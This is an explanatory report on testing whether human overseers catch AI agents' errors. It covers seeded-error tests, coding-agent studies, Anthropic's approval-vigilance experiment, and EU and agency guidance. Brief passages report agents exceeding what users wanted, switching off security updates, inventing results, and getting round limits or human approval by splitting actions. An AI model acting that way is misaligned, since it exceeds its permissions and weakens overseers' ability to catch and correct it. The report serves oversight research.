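| A | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| B | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Team B catches more errors than team A only because it rejects more requests, both correct and incorrect. It is no better at telling the two apart. Team C catches the same share of errors as team A but is much worse at distinguishing correct requests from incorrect ones.

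The remedies differ too. Team C probably needs better evidence or more training. Team A may need different instructions or incentives, since its lean towards approval could reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. The lean could also be a sensible response to a queue in which most requests are right.

Team B's higher hit rate does not necessarily make it the better team for the company. In a month with 10 wrong requests and 90 right ones, team B would catch two more wrong requests than team A but reject about 13 more right ones. Each of those 13 rejections could leave an intruder with a working login. If leaving an intruder with access does more harm than locking out an innocent employee for an hour, the company is safer with team A.

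These formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong actions follows two bell curves of equal width, which is only an approximation. They don't work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so analysts usually adjust such rates slightly first. An organisation should always report the two rates alongside the sensitivity and bias.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

The analysts caught 24 of 40 seeded errors, or 60%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such errors they would catch in the long run is wide, from about 45% to 74%.

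| Seeded errors | Caught | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 40 | 24 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| 160 | 96 | 60% | 52% to 67% |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

Using four times as many errors makes the interval about half as wide. The sensitivity is also uncertain. With 40 wrong requests and 40 right ones, team A's estimate of 1.53 is compatible with a true value between about 0.9 and 2.2.

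Improvement is especially hard to show with a small test. If the company redesigns its approval screen and the analysts then catch 30 of 40 new errors, their hit rate has risen from 60% to 75%, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. As in tests of the agent itself, near-identical cases add little information, so the 40 errors should not be versions of the same mistake.

### When software checks first

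Analysts cannot review all 10,000 of the alert agent's monthly decisions, so the company might use automated monitoring to choose which ones they see. An error then has to pass through two stages before anyone corrects it. If the monitoring passes on 90% of wrong actions and people catch 60% of those, the company catches 54%:

Overall hit rate = share passed on × share of those caught = 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54

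Of the agent's 200 wrong decisions in a month, monitoring misses 20. The other 180 reach analysts, who catch 108 and miss 72. Perfect monitoring would raise the overall hit rate from 54% to only 60%, while analysts who caught 80% of the errors they saw would raise it to 72%. Even perfect analysts would catch only 90% of the errors, because they never see the 20 that monitoring misses.

The calculation works only if the 60% was measured on errors that the monitoring passes on. Those may be the obvious errors, which are also easier for people to catch. The company should therefore seed some errors before the monitoring stage and count how many get through the whole process undetected.

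The monitoring also raises false alarms. If it passes on 5% of the 9,800 right decisions, the analysts receive 490 right decisions along with the 180 wrong ones, so 27% of the decisions in their queue are wrong. If it passes on 20%, they receive 1,960 right decisions, and only 8% of the queue is wrong. More sensitive monitoring can therefore lower the analysts' hit rate, because they have less time for each case and errors make up a smaller share of their queue.

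A second reviewer who checks the same cases can raise the hit rate. EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work one after the other from those who judge without seeing each other's decisions. If two analysts each catch 60% of errors independently and either can block a request, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). The real figure is likely to be lower because some errors are hard for everyone. An analyst who can see that a colleague has already approved a request may also check it less carefully. Blocking a request whenever either analyst objects also raises the false-alarm rate.

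### Workload, time, corrections and authority

The hit rate shows how many errors overseers miss but not why they miss them. A few further measures can help to explain it.

Workload is the number of decisions an analyst has to make per hour and how demanding she finds them. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes airport data in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, reports that the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time and that little is known about how performance changes over that period. Security analysts do more varied work, so these limits may not suit them. The company can test this by placing seeded errors at different points in a shift, and on busy and quiet days, and comparing the hit rates.

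Time per decision can reveal approvals made too quickly for anyone to have checked the request. If opening the three relevant records takes at least 40 seconds, an analyst who approves a request after five seconds cannot have read them. A long time is much weaker evidence that she read them, since she may have been answering the phone. The minimum time depends on the decision. EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a picture shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence.

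The quality of the correction matters because rejecting a wrong request does not always solve the problem. Suppose two employees are named John Smith, an intruder has stolen one's password, and the agent asks to disable the other's account. If the analyst only rejects the request, the intruder still has access. If analysts reject 24 of 40 seeded errors but take the right next step in only 18 cases, they have caught 60% of the errors and properly corrected 45%.

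Authority to refuse is harder to measure. It is part of the control and power that overseers need, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), but an analyst may have it only on paper. In Poland, employment advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, EDPS reports. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, staff had targets for the number of debt notices they issued, and many processed the notices without proper review.

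The debrief can separate this problem from inattention. Suppose the analysts approved 16 of the 40 seeded errors, and say afterwards that they had doubts about six of those but did not want to hold up the queue. More training in how to spot errors would not help with those six. People may later claim doubts they did not have, so it is better to let them record doubts on the approval screen at the time. The company can also count how often managers reverse a refusal, and mark some seeded errors as urgent requests from a senior executive.

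### Problems and remedies

**The seeded errors may not resemble real ones.** *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners found visible flaws in 24% of a sample of false threat images. Such flaws can reveal that an image is a test. An overseer might similarly recognize an invented request to disable an account because the employee has no email history.

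Seeding too narrow a range of errors can distort what the analysts look for as well as the test result. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, people looked for either a T or an O. When every extra display contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but not the other. If all the company's seeded errors involve travel, the analysts may learn to check travel bookings and get no better at noticing a failed search.

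The company can base most test cases on errors the agent has actually made, include different types of error, and report the hit rate for each type. It still cannot plant a kind of error nobody has thought of. It also has to leave out cases on which experts disagree, so the errors in the test will probably be clearer than those in real work.

**Overseers may learn the test.** At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate on false images rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images, but the data could not distinguish between these explanations. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the average hit rate approaches 90%. Analysts who read text may remember a striking case after seeing it once and mention it to colleagues,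 so the company should probably use each case only once per team.

Immediate feedback may make overseers less careful. A screener who learns that a suspicious item was fake may assume that the rest of the bag is safe. An analyst could likewise relax after finding the day's seeded error, so the number of seeded errors per day should vary and sometimes be zero.

**The test can damage trust.** Analysts may feel that their employer is trying to trick them, particularly if a low score affects their pay. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. The company should tell its analysts in advance that it runs such tests and how it uses the results, but not when the tests will happen. It should also look beyond the individual for the causes of a missed error. The EDPS warns against scapegoating overseers for failures caused by bad procedures or too many alerts. If most of the team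 misses the same error, the approval screen is a more likely cause than carelessness.

The test may also make the agent look worse than it is. An analyst who has just seen several seeded errors may start to reject good requests, which would show up as a rising false-alarm rate. Telling her how often the agent is actually wrong should help.

**Testing takes time away from real work.** At five minutes each, 80 test requests take the analysts almost seven hours over four months. Preparing them takes about 80 hours if each needs an hour of research and checking. An analyst might also dismiss a real attack as another test, so everyone should treat every case as real until the debrief, and the company should suspend testing during a serious incident. Where even a small mix-up could do harm, a simulated queue is safer, although analysts who know they are in a simulation will probably concentrate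 harder than usual.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of testing with checklists, which cover items such as whether overseers have had training and whether a stop button exists. Checklists are easy to use, but an organisation can tick every item and still have overseers who miss errors. Tests provide direct evidence, but they require expertise and may need repeating whenever the AI system or the staff change. An organisation can combine the two by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. For the alert agent, the company could use a checklist for low-stakes actions, such as changing an alert's priority, and reserve seeded errors for disabled accounts and closed alerts.

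## How well do people oversee agents in practice?

Researchers have begun to run such tests on people who work with AI agents. Most of the evidence comes from programming, partly because it is easier to show that code is wrong than to show that an agent should have left an alert open. People missed many of the errors, but the share they caught varied greatly between tasks.

### An experiment with faulty code

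In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write short Python programs with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly wrong in another and silently wrong in the third.

Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in the code. Visibly wrong code failed these checks, and a comment explained the problem. Silently wrong code passed because, as the instructions had warned, the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could expose this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

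Dissanayake and colleagues measured perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check it. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

By contrast, in the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants went beyond the required checks in 65 (92%) but fixed only 28 of the defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

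The researchers traced where the checking broke down:

| Step reached | Tasks | Why the others stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Checked more than required | 65 of 71 | Six relied on the required checks alone |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | Most of the rest re-ran a supplied example or simply asked the agent to check its code |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | Five tested for a different problem |
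| Recognised the defect | 30 | Five had the evidence but misread it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | Four did not manage to correct it |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects without a targeted test, for example by reading the code.

In 25 tasks, people checked something but not the right thing. This was the largest loss between stages, and counting checks would not have revealed it. For example, an analyst who rereads the alert agent's summary before approving a request has checked something, but she will not discover that one of the agent's searches timed out.

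The time participants spent on a silent defect was a better sign of whether they fixed it than their confidence was. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, although some of the extra time probably went into the repair itself. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed a defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

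Skill seemed to matter too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did.

### Why the second round went better

After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed. In the second round, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They chose better checks and understood the results better, but did not check more often. The share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%.

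This suggests that feedback can improve oversight quickly. But the feedback may also have taught participants to expect traps, as one of them said afterwards, and they had more practice by then. Their confidence fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, so they had not become much better at knowing when they were wrong.

A visible failure may also make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after visibly wrong code, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, people who oversee a reliable agent will seldom see the failures that would make them more alert.

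The overall hit rate of 39% is specific to this study's tasks and conditions. Success on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average. Participants also had little at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which probably made them more alert.

### What developers and scientists do at work

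Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers described four kinds of oversight work:

- They set limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task.
- They planned the work with the agent and divided it into small pieces.
- They watched the agent while it ran.
- They reviewed the result afterwards.

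The developers rarely watched the agent closely, but they noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that when something went wrong, correcting the agent midway did not work and it was better to stop it and start again.

Most of the checking therefore happened at the end, where developers relied on shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the output for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

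Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair, since developers who carefully checked everything would lose much of the time the agent saves. But Dissanayake and colleagues show that developers who take one of these shortcuts can miss defects, because every silent defect in their experiment passed the required tests.

The developers checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. These are the developers' own accounts, and interviews cannot measure how many errors they missed. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Checking only at the end would be riskier on longer tasks.

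Passi and Singh saw a similar pattern during their fieldwork in a biology laboratory. The scientists examined their agents' results and logs afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously. In one task, an agent had to label each frame of a video according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions when a fly walks. If the graph did not show this, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

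This check is quick and does not depend on the agent's own account, but it can miss errors. For example, Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The program still runs and the graph still looks plausible. A security analyst could face the same problem if an agent combined two logs recorded in different time zones.

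### What happens when people approve each action

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off, according to usage data in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate as 93%.

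Like other approval rates, these figures do not measure how carefully people check. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. This may be true, but a user might also reject a sound plan just to have it refined.

Anthropic tested vigilance more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, whereas Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The published figures imply the following breakdown:

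| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Automated check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers and the software together would have stopped 943 commands if either could block one, only six more than the software alone. Having a person approve every action therefore added almost no protection beyond the software here.

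Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop. Testers who approved requests without reading them may also have got through more requests, and so made up a larger share of those who reached 50.

This comparison warrants caution. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the automated check. The testers were not protecting their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The head-to-head figures also leave out false alarms.

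In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

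Data from real sessions also favor the automated check, though less clearly than the experiment does. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm.

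### What security analysts do

In a review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a mistaken request to disable an account. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, as when nobody reopens a wrongly closed alert.

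Security staff seem especially worried about omissions. Participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on language models as a bigger risk than the models inventing facts. One said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Many still wanted to adopt the technology because of competitive pressure.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* studied how six analysts at a university used its alert-investigation tool on 108 alerts over four months. The analysts kept at least part of the tool's draft report in 91% of cases, its verdict in 67% and its recommended action in 69%. They therefore sometimes used its evidence without accepting its judgement.

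When analysts disagreed with the tool, however, they nearly always chose a milder response. They removed the recommended action from 34 reports and never added or strengthened one. They closed as harmless 26 of the 40 alerts that the tool had labeled uncertain. The published counts also imply that they accepted all 38 of its verdicts that an alert was harmless, so they missed any that were wrong.

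The analysts may well have been right. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts concerned a type of network connection that students at the university often set up, and the tool had no access to that information. One analyst also asked where an internet address came from and found that the tool had invented it. The researchers conclude that the analysts stayed vigilant, but they did not independently check the verdicts, so they cannot say how many errors the analysts missed. The researchers had also built the tool, and the analysts chose which alerts to use it on.

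*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a design that avoids some of these problems. The researchers asked 167 security analysts to sort 25 emails each, and experts had already established which emails were malicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts, another saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, and a third saw them in random order. Comparing the groups separates the effect of seeing a verdict from the effect of seeing the most suspicious emails first. A company could run a similar trial with old alerts.

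A workflow can also rule out one kind of oversight. The product in that trial closes emails that the agent classifies as harmless, so analysts review only those it classifies as malicious. The researchers told participants that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. At that rate, about 50 of every 1,000 emails closed this way would be malicious.

### How far the coding results carry over

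The percentages from the coding studies do not apply to security work. A developer has a list of requirements and can rerun a program with different input. A security analyst often has no such test, and an intruder may have deleted the evidence. But she is also trained to suspect deception, and her employer may require her to consult records that the agent did not supply. The coding studies do not show which of these differences matters more.

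The ways oversight failed are more likely to carry over, because they do not depend on programming. An analyst can run a generic check, mistake a clean result for proof, or feel sure of a wrong decision. These failures are good reasons for a company to test its analysts, but it has to measure their hit rate itself.

### Does using agents wear down the skills that oversight needs?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over routine work, its operators get less practice, yet they still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Mitchell and her colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents, as people who hand over work gradually lose the knowledge and attention they need to judge it.

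The paper adds that this could make the agents worse. If developers train a system on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write confident summaries that discourage closer inspection. This is plausible, but the paper does not show that it has happened.

The evidence for loss of skill is suggestive but indirect. The paper cites an observational study that raised concern that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies had lost some of their own skill. This is the most relevant example because it concerns trained professionals. But those doctors used AI to help them examine patients, not to act alone under their supervision, and an observational study cannot rule out other causes.

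The paper also cites early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions, but this may only mean that they were doing less of the work at the time. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one participant said their coding skills were "getting rusty". None of this shows that people catch fewer of an agent's errors after months of overseeing it.

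In the coding experiment, however, frequent users of agents did no worse than others, and everyone was more likely to find defects after feedback.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often partway through a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. These replies show that adaptation may be difficult, but not that it will fail.

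The risk is probably greatest for people who are still learning, because they may never acquire the skills that an experienced analyst might lose by relying on such a tool. Most analysts in the university study were students, and the job was meant to give them experience. Towards the end of the study, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", their name for the tool.

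A company can check for this by giving its analysts a few old alerts every three months to solve without the agent. Comparing the results with their seeded-error tests helps to identify the problem:

| Accuracy without the agent | Hit rate on the agent's errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falling | Analysts can still do the work but check the agent less carefully |
| Falling | Falling | Analysts are losing the skill itself |
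| Falling | Steady | Skill is declining, but other safeguards, such as a better approval screen, may be making up for it |

Analysts who check less carefully may need breaks or fewer requests, while those losing the skill need practice, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI. They also suggest having people record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, though they acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Tracking individual performance can turn into workplace surveillance.

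### Can people oversee thousands of agents?

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each make 10,000 decisions a month, as the alert agent does. If people spent three minutes reviewing each decision, the reviews would take 500,000 hours a month, which is more than 3,300 reviewers working 150 hours each.

Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSousa, told a security conference that a human in the loop is too slow for many defences against attacks by AI agents (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*). He said a breach can now take as little as 30 seconds.

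ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* argues that people should audit the rules and limits that agents work under instead of approving each action, because nobody can reliably find a tiny deviation in a 10,000-line log. Software would monitor individual actions, and people would review a sample. Many security leaders would still require human approval for the riskiest actions. ISACA's *RSA 2026* describes an emerging model in which an agent must get a person's sign-off before it transfers money, releases code or opens sensitive data. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports similar calls for human oversight of high-risk actions, combined with controls on each agent.

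The results from Anthropic's testers support this approach, since people who faced a long series of requests caught very little. But when a company has many different agents, sampled review can easily miss a faulty one. A reviewer with 150 hours a month can examine 3,000 decisions, which is only three for each of 1,000 agents. If one agent gets 10% of its decisions wrong, there is about a 73% chance that all three of its sampled decisions will be right (0.9³). The company should therefore take larger samples from agents that can do more harm and from those that have recently changed.

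People who supervise from a distance must also be able to stop an agent quickly. In early results from a 2026 ISACA poll, 56% of respondents did not know how fast they could halt an AI system during a security incident. An organisation that doesn't know this is not ready to stop requiring human approval for dangerous actions.

Passi and Singh raise a different objection. They warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This could easily happen if a supplier designs the agent, managers set its limits and software monitors it, but an analyst's name appears on the form. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its credentials or challenge its output, and to give those people enough time and training.

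This is a strong argument against leaving an analyst responsible for a system she cannot change, but a weaker one for requiring approval of every action. A person clicking through her fiftieth request may also be responsible without having real control. Passi and Singh themselves accept that agents lose much of their value if users must review everything. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether limits and monitoring leave anyone able to correct the system than about how many actions people should approve.

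A company can check whether responsibility matches control by counting how many wrong decisions each overseer had a real chance to stop. Suppose the alert agent's analysts review every request to disable an account and a random 100 of the 9,500 closed alerts. Of the month's 200 wrong decisions, they would see the 10 wrong requests and, on average, one or two of the 150 wrong closures. They can also reverse the 40 wrong isolations, but only once someone reports them. The company can reasonably hold the analysts responsible for how they handle the cases they see. The head of security operations, who decided that reviewing 100 closed alerts was enough, should be responsible for the roughly 148 wrong closures that nobody reviewed.

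## What do laws and official guidance ask organisations to show?

Laws and official guidance mostly call for evidence that an organisation has overseers, stop controls and logs, and rarely for evidence of how many of an agent's errors the overseers catch. By the definitions in NIST's measurement guide, having a named overseer is an implementation measure, while the share of seeded errors the analysts caught (60%) is an effectiveness measure.

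### Oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets separate duties for providers, which develop an AI system, and deployers, which use it. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both. The duties on oversight and logging cover only "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. The others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or running critical infrastructure.

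The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It lists what overseers must be able to do. The right-hand column below gives a suggested measure for each ability. These measures are not part of the Act.

| What overseers must be able to do | What would show that they do it |
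|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Share of seeded failures they notice |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Hit rate and false-alarm rate |
| Interpret its output correctly | Accuracy in judging its decisions after reading its explanations |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Rollback success rate, and how often managers reverse a refusal |
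| Stop it in a safe state | Intervention time in a stop drill |

The Act says that overseers must be "enabled" to do these things, but the article gives no measure or minimum score for deciding whether they are. A provider could argue that a working stop button and a clear manual are enough, even if most overseers never notice an error. A regulator could reply that the article also requires oversight to be effective, so a provider whose own tests show that people miss most errors has not complied. The regulator's reading seems closer to the article's aim of preventing or minimising risks.

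The wording on automation bias is especially weak, because an analyst can know all about the problem and still approve a wrong request.

Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The article does not require anyone to measure how many errors the second check catches.

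The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system in use. If deployers have reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

According to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart can show who the overseer is, but not whether she has time to check a request or whether her manager lets her refuse one.

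Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Logs kept that long would still have been available in the Australian government portal case, where the affected agency learned of the intrusion after 84 days. Neither article requires companies to test whether they can reconstruct a decision from their logs, so a company could keep every log for the full period and discover only after an incident that nobody can use them to explain a decision.

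### Do these duties cover security agents?

The invented company's alert agent is probably not high-risk. If it were, the most likely reason would be that Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure. But ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* reproduces the Act's explanation that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components.

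The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, interpret the categories. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples based on these guidelines, including an AI system that watches an electricity grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts security staff. The Commission considers this system outside the high-risk category and notes that it operates independently of the systems that control the physical grid.

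That example covers a system that only raises alerts. Suppose an electricity company lets its alert agent isolate any computer, including those its engineers use to control the grid. The agent's purpose is still cybersecurity, but it no longer operates independently of the grid's controls. Isolating one of those computers by mistake could leave engineers unable to prevent an outage. The Act's definition of a safety component also includes a component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", which might describe this agent. The recital supports the opposite reading. The company could largely avoid the question by removing the agent's permission to isolate those computers, which would also make the agent safer.

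In its other examples, the Commission distinguishes between very similar systems. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because it then lacks a direct safety function.

A security agent could also be high-risk for other reasons. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that a system outside the critical infrastructure category may still fall under the rules for regulated products. Annex III also covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A security agent might come into scope if a company also used it to score employees for carelessness, but not simply because it disables an account when an intruder has stolen the password. The IAPP article therefore advises companies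 to keep an approved note explaining why a system is or is not high-risk.

Providers and deployers of any AI system, including the alert agent, must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty. Companies no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A company can therefore probably comply by training its analysts, without testing whether they catch more errors afterwards.

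### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
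| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. This could matter for agents, because their suppliers often replace the underlying model. A new model can change which errors an agent makes, so there is a good argument for treating at least some replacements as significant changes.

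The Omnibus gives late standards as one of the main reasons for the delay. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has formally recognised as supporting a law. Companies do not have to follow one, but if a provider does, authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard could therefore settle what "effectively" means in Article 14, for example by specifying how to test an interface with real overseers.

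No such answer is available yet, because prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, was still a draft in late September. ISO/IEC 24970 will not provide one either, because an international standard does not by itself create the legal presumption. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* confirms that work on the European standards is continuing despite the postponement.

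### The six-agency guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, with two American agencies (CISA and the NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is advice and creates no legal duties. The agencies divide the risks of agents into five kinds:

| Kind of risk | Example from the guidance |
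|---|---|
| **Privilege** | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings, not only those of the person it is helping |
| **Design and configuration** | Poor separation between systems lets an attacker move from one agent to others |
| **Behaviour** | An agent told to keep a system running switches off security updates to avoid restarts |
| **Structural** | One agent invents a result, and others accept it as true |
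| **Accountability** | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it |

An overseer who sees a wrong request and approves it does not fit easily into any of these categories. Under accountability, the agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. That warning concerns people seeing too little, but the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were shown each command.

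The guidance tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, this would rule out the alert agent, which reads sensitive security data and can let an intruder continue by closing an alert. But the agencies also recommend controls for riskier actions. They want a human to approve any high-impact action, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. For high-stakes actions, they also want several agents to agree. These controls would have little purpose if agents were used only for low-risk tasks, so the rule is perhaps best understood as a starting point. The agencies also suggest beginning with limited autonomy and expanding or reducing it in response to evaluations.

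They recommend extensive testing, mainly of the agent. Organisations should attack their own agents to find weaknesses, check their registry against the agents actually running, and rehearse their response to a compromised agent. The recommendation closest to a test of oversight is to assess regularly whether an agent can get round its safeguards, including human approval. For example, an engineer could check whether the alert agent can avoid a limit on large isolations by splitting one into many small ones. But the guidance includes no test of whether an analyst notices an ordinary mistake in a request that reaches her.

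The agencies also consider current evaluation methods so sensitive to wording and circumstances that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible. They advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until these methods improve. The limits of agent testing are also a reason to test overseers, who may have to catch problems the tests missed.

### Singapore's framework

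Singapore's framework for agents is also voluntary, but it is more explicit about whether oversight works. The first version, which IMDA published in January 2026, advised organisations to audit the effectiveness of human oversight regularly but did not explain how. Version 1.5, published on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, suggests three ways to do it:

- Track how often people reject or change the agent's actions. IMDA says a low override rate may mean that they approve everything automatically.
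- Track how long they take to respond. A short time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.
- Look for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from those of their colleagues.

These figures can show where to look, but they are activity metrics and do not reveal whether reviewers notice mistakes.

An audit that looks for unusual reviewers can flag the wrong person. Suppose five analysts each review 100 requests, of which 10 are wrong. Four approve everything, and the fifth rejects exactly the 10 wrong requests. Her override rate is 10% and everyone else's is 0%, so the audit would flag the only analyst who caught any errors. Adding seeded errors would correct this, because the audit could then compare the analysts' hit rates and false-alarm rates.

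Organisations could also test other advice in version 1.5. IMDA recommends refusing an agent's action by default when its approvers can't be reached. The company could switch off its approval service in a test environment and check that no account gets disabled. IMDA also suggests asking reviewers for a written justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. A second analyst could compare these justifications with the logs, although reviewers under pressure may start pasting the same sentence each time.

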